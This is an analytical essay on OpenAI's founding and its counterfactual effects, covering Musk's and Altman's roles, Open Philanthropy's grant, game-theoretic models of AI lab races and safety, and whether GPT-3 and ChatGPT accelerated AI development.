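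Larry Page's insult to Musk during an argument at a party may have strengthened Musk's resolve, but it can't have started the OpenAI project if the party was in July 2015, as Metz and colleagues report. By then Altman had already proposed the lab, and Musk had agreed to his plan on 24 June. Some people still think OpenAI's founding depended on the insult. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which would make Musk's account of its role more plausible.

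Recruitment was a more fragile part of the plan. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer. Musk asked whether Sutskever had firmly agreed to join, and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. If Sutskever had stayed at Google, OpenAI might still have opened, but with less chance of becoming important.

At the trial, Musk said of OpenAI, "Without me, it would not exist," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The documents do not support his further testimony, reported by The Decoder, that he came up with the idea and provided all of the initial funding. The earliest proposal among the released emails is Altman's, to which Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation". OpenAI's early assets included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to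 ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Musk's case is stronger on recruitment, because his fame and his willingness to phone anyone who wavered were hard to replace.

A lab founded a few years later would probably have been an ordinary company. By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought that the non-profit form might no longer be right for OpenAI. xAI began as a for-profit company, and Musk agreed under cross-examination that being for-profit creates some safety risk, including at xAI. But OpenAI became a business too, so a lab founded later might not have ended up very different.

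Without OpenAI, Google would therefore most likely have faced serious competitors by the early 2020s, but it would have had a comfortable lead for more years before then. The effect of founding OpenAI, good or bad, depends mostly on what Google would have done with those extra years.

### The dispute over cooperation before 2015

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the first people to argue that superintelligence could kill everyone, thinks OpenAI did its worst damage on the day it was announced. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that the launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He believed a spirit of cooperation had been starting to form among the people working on AI, and that OpenAI destroyed it. If he is right, the founding would have been a disaster even if OpenAI had never trained a good model.

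Some cooperation did exist. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. Musk and DeepMind's founders signed the resulting open letter, which called for more research on making AI safe and beneficial. Musk also gave the institute $10 million that year (The New York Times, 2018). The board that DeepMind's founders had demanded from Google first met on 14 August 2015, at SpaceX. Musk attended, as did Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who later sat on OpenAI's board.

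Hassabis hoped that the best AI scientists would work together on a single, safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre, as the Manhattan Project's physicists had in New Mexico. A single project would have had nobody to race against. Many people who worried about AI in the early 2010s similarly hoped that DeepMind would keep its lead, go slowly and avoid hype.

By Mallaby's account, Hassabis was furious when OpenAI launched. He had invited Musk and Hoffman to the August meeting in good faith, and he thought they had used what they heard there to double-cross him. The emails partly support him, because they show that Musk had agreed to Altman's plan seven weeks before the meeting, so he hosted DeepMind's safety board while helping to plan a competitor. But they also show that Musk already had the idea before the meeting.

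When Yudkowsky's remark came up on LessWrong, several people asked what cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have wrecked. They had a point, since the Puerto Rico letter did not commit anyone to slow down or share anything. Musk had no control over DeepMind once Google owned it, whatever he said at a board meeting. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, still had to press Google to agree to proper oversight, and Facebook had already turned down DeepMind's conditions. One commenter thought that the race had long been out of control and that nobody knew who all the competitors were.

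The launch damaged trust between the leaders of OpenAI and DeepMind much more than it damaged contact between their safety researchers. Fortune (2017) reported that the two labs jointly developed an algorithm in 2017, and Musk and Hassabis both attended a later meeting with Bostrom and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI lab.

Yudkowsky weakens his own case in a passage on the quotation site Quotewise, where he says that OpenAI came out of a conference on the risk of AI disaster, probably the one in Puerto Rico. He thought founding OpenAI was the worst possible response, because nobody knew how to build AI safely and it would be dangerous whoever owned it. But if the conference helped produce OpenAI, the people who were supposed to cooperate already disagreed about what they were afraid of. Yudkowsky also helped start the contest he deplored by introducing Hassabis to Thiel, whose firm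 put about $2.25 million into DeepMind.

His defenders can answer that cooperation has to start somewhere, and that two leading labs are harder to coordinate than one. They can argue this without thinking OpenAI was worse than DeepMind. One of them said it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was bound to happen. His reviewer on LessWrong was not convinced, and pointed out that countries have signed treaties on nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than America and China are now. But the United States and the Soviet Union had built thousands of warheads before they signed any such treaty, so the comparison shows only that rivals can limit a race after it has started.

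Nobody had made an agreement for OpenAI to break, but its founding did end whatever chance there was that DeepMind would absorb its most likely rivals into one project. That chance was probably small, because Google would have had to give up some control over one of its most promising purchases, and Musk, who was still bitter about losing DeepMind, would have had to accept a minor role. Someone who thinks a race between labs is very likely to end in catastrophe may still see the end of even a small chance of avoiding one as a great loss.

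### What insiders expected in 2018

In early 2018, some of the people who knew OpenAI best expected it to fail, which suggests that its later importance was not inevitable.

On 31 January Musk told the other leaders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy explained why in an email to Musk that night. DeepMind had cost about $250 million to run in 2016, not counting computing, and he guessed that it now cost about $500 million a year. Google's parent company could easily afford this out of annual profits of about $20 billion. OpenAI was burning cash and had no way to raise money on that scale. Karpathy warned that OpenAI might be making things worse by continuing to publish its research, because Google could immediately copy any advance and run it on far more computers.

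Karpathy thought that a for-profit OpenAI would attract investors, but that building a product would take a long time and distract it from research. He thought attaching OpenAI to Tesla was the only promising way to get enough money within a decade. Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right", but wrote that even with Tesla, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small.

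Both men had an interest in this conclusion. Karpathy worked for Musk at Tesla, and Musk had been trying to combine OpenAI with Tesla since late 2017. But Musk was just as gloomy in December 2018, ten months after he left the board. He put the chance of OpenAI being relevant at "0%. Not 1%", and said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

Musk said that the chance was zero without a dramatic change in execution and resources, a condition people usually leave out when they quote this as a misjudgement. Altman was already working on a deal with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion the next year. Karpathy's forecast looks worse, because OpenAI found its capital without Tesla and released ChatGPT less than five years after he doubted it could build a product in time. Brockman, who answered Musk the same evening, was right that OpenAI should expand on its own. He was too optimistic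 about safety, which he wrongly thought OpenAI was on course to solve, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

If Musk's and Karpathy's forecasts were reasonable, then in most of the futures that looked likely in early 2018, OpenAI ended up as a minor lab that had given Google some free research. Founding it was therefore a smaller gamble, for good or ill, than it seems now, and much of the responsibility for what followed belongs to the people who arranged the Microsoft deal in 2019. The forecasts are also a reason to be cautious about the comparison worlds above, because few people were better placed than Musk and Karpathy to judge which labs would matter, and they badly underrated the one they had helped to build.

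### How much difference the grant made

OpenAI was already fifteen months old when Open Philanthropy made the grant, though some critics write as if the grant created it. The most detailed public argument about what would have happened without the grant took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. It began when someone asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its board seat.

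Moskovitz, whose money had largely paid for the grant, was among those who replied. He had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, and he put the probability of OpenAI not starting up at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and therefore raised its next round and created its for-profit arm earlier than 2019, or that the other early donors might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's participation had slowed things down and was sceptical that it had sped them up.

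Another commenter found it odd that OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had an equally good way to raise the money. Moskovitz replied that young organisations routinely give seats to their major funders. He recalled Altman's attitude as being that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join, and "no worries if not". Moskovitz was defending his own grant, partly from memory, but the accounts give his view some support.

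| What to compare the grant with | Amount | Size of the grant beside it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending in 2017 | $28.7 million | One year's $10 million is 35% |
| OpenAI's spending in 2018 | $51.5 million | One year's $10 million is 19% |
| DeepMind's costs in 2016, without computing | About $250 million | One year's $10 million is 4% |
| Musk's donations to OpenAI | $38 million | The whole $30 million is 79% |
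| The pledges at OpenAI's launch | $1 billion | The whole $30 million is 3% |

Hoffman and his critics could disagree sharply about whether $30 million was a lot of money. It was tiny beside the pledges and DeepMind's budget, but OpenAI was spending very little. OpenAI's tax filings, compiled by Civic Intelligence, show that its spending rose by $17.4 million between 2016 and 2017, and $10 million would cover more than half of that increase. Open Philanthropy also ended up giving nearly four-fifths as much as Musk did.

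The yearly shares are rough because donors did not always pay in the year they pledged. In *Schedule O*, an attachment to its tax return, OpenAI disclosed a $20 million contribution that an unnamed donor pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. The amount matches what Open Philanthropy would still have owed after a first payment of $10 million, but paying it all in 2018 would not fit the three-year schedule it had announced.

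Paying for 35% of OpenAI's 2017 budget also wouldn't make Open Philanthropy responsible for 35% of what OpenAI did that year. OpenAI took in $33.2 million in 2017. If $10 million of that came from the grant, then without it OpenAI would have fallen about $5.4 million short of what it spent. One of its rich donors could have covered the gap, in which case the grant made no difference. If nobody had, OpenAI would have had to hire fewer people or run fewer experiments, and the grant's effect would depend on which hires or experiments it dropped.

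A third commenter on the forum built on this last possibility, arguing that research at the edge of a field is partly luck and that a lab with more money can try more often. If each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract a big investor, the chance of at least one breakthrough in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. OpenAI spent a total of about $80 million in 2017 and 2018, enough for 80 attempts and a 55% chance. Without two years of the grant, it would have had 60 attempts and a 45% chance. The odds are invented, but they show how a modest grant could have affected whether Microsoft ever became interested.

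The same commenter conceded that the effect shrinks if the lab has plenty of other money. With 1,000 draws, twenty more or fewer hardly matter. Moskovitz argued that OpenAI did have other places to turn, since its first donors had promised up to $1 billion and it should have been able to ask them for more. He also thought that labs could raise money without a breakthrough. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, which was purely a research lab for most of its existence, and it had needed only some smaller results and an investor who liked the story.

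Moskovitz was too confident about the billion dollars. OpenAI's total revenue from 2016 to 2018, including any Open Philanthropy money it had received, was $97 million. In September 2017 Altman saw a definite path to raising tens of millions in donations but was unsure about more. Vicarious is also a weak example, since it kept raising money without becoming a leading lab. But Moskovitz was probably right that OpenAI could have found investors. By March 2018, well before OpenAI had a product to sell, four or five large companies were interested in investing for a capped return.

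Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant would have covered seven months of OpenAI's spending at its 2018 rate. If nobody had replaced the grant, the for-profit arm that OpenAI announced in March 2019 might have come in the second half of 2018. A grant of this size could delay the for-profit arm but was unlikely to prevent it, because Altman and Brockman had concluded that they needed "billions of dollars per year", according to OpenAI's account in Euronews (2026).

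In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. This suggests that OpenAI no longer needed the grant to survive. But Altman must have been counting on money OpenAI did not yet have, perhaps from the investors he had been courting, because at the end of 2018 the non-profit had $25.9 million in assets, about six months' spending, and owed nearly all of it.

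The forum discussion left out the power struggle of 2017. That summer Musk demanded majority ownership, control of the board and the job of chief executive in a new for-profit OpenAI, and in September he said he would stop funding the non-profit until the others committed to staying. Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting his terms. They told him they had been willing to give up personal control and make themselves "easily firable" to keep working with him. Without the grant's $10 million a year, they would have had less bargaining power, and Musk would have been slightly more likely to end up running OpenAI, perhaps from inside Tesla. The difference can't be large, because the grant was only a fraction of the $100 million or more that the founders wanted to raise. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have been more dangerous under Musk than under Altman.

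Musk's departure made the remaining money more valuable. Altman testified that it raised questions about how OpenAI would pay for itself, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Open Philanthropy could not have known in March 2017 that its largest fellow donor would leave within a year. It thought it was adding money to a well-funded lab, but the grant ended up helping a struggling one get through 2018. Either way, the grant may have had only a small effect on the pace of AI. If OpenAI would have raised the money from other donors anyway, the acceleration was close to zero, and if it could not have, the grant funded several months of its work at a time when Google was spending far more.

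The $30 million could instead have paid MIRI's entire budget, at its late-2017 level, for about twelve years. In early 2016 OpenAI was offering new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. At that rate, and ignoring computers and office space, $30 million would have employed 33 alignment researchers for three years. Few people in 2017 had both the skills and the wish to do that work, so Open Philanthropy would have struggled to find that many to fund, and would have spent some of the money training people who were not yet ready. How much AI safety work the grant displaced depends on how many such people Open Philanthropy could have found or trained, and on whether it would have funded them anyway from the rest of Moskovitz's fortune.

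## How one more competitor changes the risk of an accident

Whether Google would have used a longer lead to be more careful depends on how a lab behaves when a rival is close. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out a simple mathematical answer in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI's founding. Ben Hoffman later made an informal version of their argument when he complained about giving DeepMind a credible rival.

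### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

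Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8, and another has 0.6 and 0.4. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.2, so the weaker and less careful team wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The chance would have been 20% if the stronger team had won.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

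Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and m. If m = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the full gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If m = 4, it gains only a quarter of that gap, so taking fewer precautions seldom changes who wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Since the n teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

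Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. The AI is equally safe whoever builds it, so winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team. The expected gain is ε × s × e / m.
- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has raised the chance of disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

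s = m / (n × e),

or s = 1 if the formula comes to more than 1. Extra rivals make everyone less careful because the reward for cutting a corner stays the same, while the chance that a team's own caution will matter falls. A team with no rivals has nobody to beat, so it always chooses s = 1.

With m = 1, the safety levels are as follows.

| Number of teams | Safety if e = 1 | Safety if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
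| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

At full enmity, adding a second team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. At half that enmity, a second team adds no risk, and the chance of disaster reaches 50% only when a fourth team enters.

Nobody has measured m or e for AI labs, so these figures are not forecasts. But in the model, the risk OpenAI added depends on which rivals Google would have had anyway. If OpenAI was the second serious team and enmity was high, it added most of the risk. If it was in effect the fourth, because others would have entered regardless, it added only 8 percentage points at e = 1. At e = 0.5, however, the second team adds no risk and the fourth adds 17 points.

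Musk backed OpenAI largely because he dreaded a DeepMind victory. Such high enmity counts against the founders here, because people who cared less about who won would have had less reason to cut corners on safety, though they would also have been less likely to see a reason to found OpenAI.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the case where each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. Each team then chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

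If everyone's capability is public, the leader only needs to consider the runner-up. To overtake a leader who is ahead by Δ, the runner-up must choose a safety level at least Δ lower than the leader's. The leader can add precautions until the runner-up would find that risk worth taking, which happens when the leader's safety level, s, reaches Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is 0.6 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one who is only 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2.

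The race is more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know their rivals'. With two teams, m = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and 67% if each team knows only its own or if all capabilities are public. With e = 0.5, the chance is zero if teams know nobody's capability, 56% if each knows only its own, and 42% if all are public. So once teams know their own capabilities, also knowing their rivals' can make the race safer.

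Even in this model, extra teams sometimes reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% if m = 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% if m = 5. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and the winner of a five-team race is less likely to be weak. This can't justify adding a second lab to a field of one, because a lone team takes no risks.

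In 2015 OpenAI promised to share its research and code. Bostrom distinguished this kind of openness from telling rivals how much progress a team has made. If everyone has the same algorithms, he argued, teams differ mainly in their chips and data, so the race gets closer. In the race model, a closer race means a smaller m. With two teams at full enmity, reducing m from 1 to 0.5 halves safety from 0.5 to 0.25.

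Bostrom's example was a finished AI that needs six more months of work to be safe. A lab with an eight-month lead can do that work and still be first, but a lab with a two-month lead has to choose between doing the work and being first. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

He was more positive about other kinds of openness. He thought labs should share safety techniques, and that they would be under less pressure to hurry if each expected to benefit from a rival's success. Owning stock in one another might help, for example, and in the race model it would lower e.

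He also saw a difficulty with Sutskever's plan to publish early and close later. Early openness probably causes little harm, because the results would have spread by the final stage of the race anyway. But a lab that can close whenever it likes has not committed itself to sharing AGI, so its early openness does little to prevent a monopoly.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) reached a much more favourable result for openness. If every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, nobody can get ahead, so nobody gains by hurrying. Labs then slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Gan acknowledged that real labs publish late, keep some work private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. A single lab that publishes while its competitors choose what to withhold is closer to the case Bostrom worried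 about.

### When a second team is worth the risk

The race model includes only the risk of accidents. OpenAI's founders also feared that one company would control a safe AGI, so a fair test of their decision must include the risk that the winner abuses its power.

Let w be the expected loss from such abuse once AI has been built safely, measured as a fraction of the loss from a disaster. If there is a 20% chance that the winner abuses its power, and the abuse would be half as bad as a disaster, then w = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected value of the race is s × (1 − w), where 1 means that everything goes well. A second team is worth having if

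s₂ × (1 − w₂) > s₁ × (1 − w₁),

where the small numbers stand for one team and two teams.

A second team could reduce w by keeping the first in check. This requires both to remain powerful after AGI arrives, as Altman expected when he said that many AIs would restrain a bad one. In the best case, w falls to zero. But if only one team ends up in control, the newcomer helps only if it is more trustworthy than the incumbent. A newcomer that wins half the time and would never abuse its power halves w.

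The next table shows how large w must be with one team for adding a second to be worthwhile, again assuming that m = 1 and that no team knows its own or any other team's capability.

| Enmity | Safety with two teams | Break-even w if the teams fully restrain each other | Break-even w if one team wins everything and the newcomer is perfectly trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% | 29% |
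| 0.8 | 0.63 | 38% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |

When accident risks are smaller, a second lab is worth having at a much lower w. If it raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 3% and halves w, it is worth having when w starts above about 4%. When all the risks are small, the second lab only has to lower w by more than it raises the accident risk.

People who agree about accidents can therefore still disagree about the founding. Scott Alexander thought rule by Google would be much less bad than extinction, which makes w small even if abuse is likely. Someone who expects a permanent dictatorship and thinks it nearly as bad as extinction will accept much more accident risk to avoid it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines a similar trade-off in merging the West's AGI projects. It finds the overall answer very unclear, but its tentative guess is that merging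 would be bad because it would concentrate power.

If the founders were wrong about DeepMind, their mistake did harm by raising enmity, and a rival had less abuse to prevent. Suppose their fear was justified, with w = 0.6 and e = 0.6. Google alone then gives a value of 0.4, and adding a perfectly trustworthy rival in a winner-takes-all race raises it to 0.83 × 0.7 = 0.58. Now suppose w was really 0.1, but the rivals were so averse to losing that e = 1. Google alone then gives 0.9, and adding the same rival lowers it to 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

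The risk also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. But those are also the races in which there is most reason to fear a single winner. If defenders of the founding assume a decisive race when they describe what Google might have done with AGI, they must also assume one when they estimate the accident risk that OpenAI added.

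### What later models change

The 2013 model has every team move once and leaves out timing, so nobody can bring AI forward or wait for safety research to catch up. No regulator sets a minimum level of safety, and nobody learns from one release before making the next. A new team is another random draw, but OpenAI recruited people from Google and later lost people to Anthropic. When researchers move, they take ideas and safety habits with them, and the new lab gets stronger partly by weakening the old one. The model also cannot represent a team that cares more about safety than the others, which is what OpenAI's founders said they were creating.

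*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the analysis. Two rivals, meant to represent countries rather than companies, gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period they can wait, deploy a weaker version that they understand well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. A player that loses suffers harm e, which is always less than the harm from a disaster.

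In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, greater enmity never makes a race safer, but a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A laggard with no real chance of winning waits, while a capable laggard that badly wants to win will take risks and may push the leader into taking them too. If that laggard catches up, it has less reason to take risks, and the danger falls. With moderate enmity or a weak laggard, the model gives the opposite, more familiar result that the laggard becomes dangerous only once it has caught up.

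Even safety improvements can backfire. In one example, with e = 0.3, both players always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Just above 17%, the laggard can be persuaded to hold back. Lowering the risk per attempt from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for the worry about laggards. It found that a player's position in the race affected how safely it played. However, the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and the experiment dealt with risks to the players themselves rather than to everyone.

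In most of the more recent models, extra competitors still add danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still suffer in a catastrophe.

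But the same work gives OpenAI's founders a possible defence. UChicago Harris (2026) explained that a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and that a public project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. OpenAI was not a government project, but a non-profit with binding limits on what it could release might have had nearly the same effect. Altman's proposed bylaw on dangerous releases was the sort of commitment that could have mattered. A promise to care about safety would not have been enough, because rivals have no reason to slow down for a promise that the lab can drop.

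Gan's figures make competition look very dangerous. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan's equations imply that a lone lab would choose the same pace as labs under a common rule, which puts the chance at about 6%. These figures are not independent evidence of how dangerous competition is, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would race at full speed.

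Gan's result also depends on whether a new lab adds its own danger or takes a share of a fixed total. When each lab carries a fixed amount of danger, labs may race less as more of them enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs. If one of two evenly matched labs slows down a little, the other slows down too. With three or more labs, the others may speed up instead, depending on how valuable the prize is.

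*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) departs furthest from the 2013 result. It models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily. If getting ahead of safety research carries a low risk of disaster, both firms race. If the risk is high, both keep to a safe pace, because a disaster would end their profits too. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

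Hidden progress makes the safe pace harder to maintain, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Openness about capabilities therefore reduces the danger here, whereas it increased the danger in the 2013 model. In a race with a single move, a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its own safety, but in a longer race it can see whether the rival is speeding up and respond, and both teams know this beforehand. Google and OpenAI could have restrained each other this way only if the leaders of both thought a disaster was likely enough to threaten their own interests, and Musk complained that Larry Page didn't take the danger seriously.

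Competition can also make firms too slow to release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied two firms that can release an AI now or test it first. A large first-mover advantage can make both release too early. But if tests are unreliable and the two systems are alike, each may wait for the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This assumes firms can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, which is realistic for a faulty chatbot but not for an AI that has escaped human control.

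Open Philanthropy's grant did not add a team, so it could affect the race only by changing the gap between the labs or the enmity between them. In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, or Δ/e. Suppose DeepMind leads by 0.4 and e is 0.8, which gives a safety level of 0.5. If the grant narrows the lead by 5%, to 0.38, safety falls to 0.475. If Karnofsky's presence on the board also reduces enmity by 5%, to 0.76, safety returns to 0.5. The grant was small compared with DeepMind's budget, so it probably narrowed the lead very little, and a small improvement in relations between the labs could have offset that.

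## Whether OpenAI's founding sped up AI and sharpened competition

A new lab can make AI arrive sooner, and it can also make its rivals less careful, as in the race model. Either can happen without the other. The lab might publish an idea that advances the whole field without making anyone less careful. Or it might scare its rivals into releasing systems they had already built, which would give the public new products without making AI more capable. We should therefore judge acceleration by when somebody could first build a given system, and rivalry by what labs did differently because they feared each other.

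### The contest for staff

OpenAI's effect on the market for researchers is the best documented, because its founders discussed it by email at the time. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He said DeepMind had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference. This was a rumour about a competitor, but OpenAI acted on it. The day after the launch, it raised its offer to each founding researcher from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

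In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk some examples of what other companies were paying or offering.

| Researcher | Company | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000 in total |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google (current job) | $165,000 plus $600,000 in stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook (current job) | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook (verbal offer) | About $1.25 million |
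| New recruits | OpenAI (standard offer) | $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus |

Google and Facebook were already paying far more than OpenAI when it joined this bidding, and Brockman worried that Tulloch would balk at the pay cut. Moving a researcher from one lab to another also does little by itself to speed up AI. Dario Amodei, who later led the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, worked at Google before he joined OpenAI in mid-2016, according to a Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished. If he had stayed, he might have built something similar with Google's much larger supply of chips.

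The contest probably did more to make OpenAI hurry. Musk told Brockman to offer more, or DeepMind would beat them. A few days earlier he had asked for "a high sense of urgency" and said OpenAI had to achieve something significant within six to nine months to get leading researchers' attention. A lab that can't match Google's salaries has to attract people with results, and OpenAI was under that pressure from its first months.

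### GPT-3 and the turn to scale

OpenAI's early research probably didn't change anyone's timetable much. Some of it helped competitors directly. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms in its "parkour" work, in which simulated figures learned to run and jump over obstacles. Other projects went badly, including Universe, which was meant to train AI to play games and use a computer as people do.

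OpenAI affected the pace of AI and competition mainly through its language models. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) are transformers that it trained to predict the next word in a text. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and it could translate, answer questions and write passable prose without separate training for each task.

Google could have built GPT-3 first. In January 2020, four months before OpenAI published GPT-3, Google described Meena, a chatbot trained with about 1.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, more than a third of GPT-3's 3 × 10²³. In 2016 it had trained a translation system with roughly 350 times the computation expected from the trend for language systems at the time. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power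 to build a model like GPT-3. But they had not yet realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow.

Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, combined three estimates to calculate that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months.

- The average trend in training computation would have reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months after its publication. He gave this a weight of 30%.
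- Language models about ten times above the trend were common, and on that basis GPT-3 was only 2 months early. He gave this 50%.
- A researcher at a safety lab remarked that GPT-3 had pushed other labs towards large models about a year sooner. He gave this 20%.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months. Most of it comes from the first estimate, although Cottier thought the second was closer to what he wanted to measure. Without the first, the average would fall to about five months.

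Cottier separately estimated how much knowing that GPT-3 existed had sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models. His best guess was six months, with a range of 1 to 18. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told him that colleagues at DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, before GPT-3 came out. Irving said that GPT-3 nevertheless "did add an organizational push". Since Irving had come from OpenAI, OpenAI may have influenced DeepMind's plans even before it published GPT-3.

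OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind responded with a better model, Gopher, which it published 19 months later. But DeepMind had finished training Gopher in December 2020, only 7 months after GPT-3's publication, and kept it private for a year. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would mean DeepMind finished 14 months after OpenAI. Comparing only publication dates therefore makes DeepMind look further behind than it was, and might also lead someone to overstate how much OpenAI had sped up the field.

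The delay in publishing GPT-3 is evidence of both caution and rivalry. An OpenAI staff member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back partly because of concerns about AGI. The staff member also said the wait was nerve-racking because another lab might publish first. OpenAI tried to write the paper without creating hype, but excitement came later, when people who had access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's commercial service posted demonstrations on Twitter. Cottier ranked this publicity as the most important factor in helping others build similar models.

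### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opened by suggesting that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. In Daily Sabah's version of the story, four unnamed people described how ChatGPT's launch came about.

In 2022 some OpenAI employees were building what they called a "super-assistant", while John Schulman was reportedly working separately on a chat interface. OpenAI considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, its next large model. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of them remembered suddenly having two weeks to ship it.

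Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022, and later said it had held it back to do safety research. It released Claude a few months after ChatGPT, but the gap between the launches doesn't show that Anthropic was behind, because it had a working chatbot well before ChatGPT came out. How the two compared in quality at that point is unknown.

If the four people are right, the ChatGPT launch is a clear example of a race dynamic. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so the change of plan brought the launch forward by about 15 weeks, assuming OpenAI would have kept to the March date. Daily Sabah does not report that OpenAI dropped any safety test to save time. Two weeks is very little time to test a new product, but the underlying model was not new to OpenAI, which was already selling access to similar ones.

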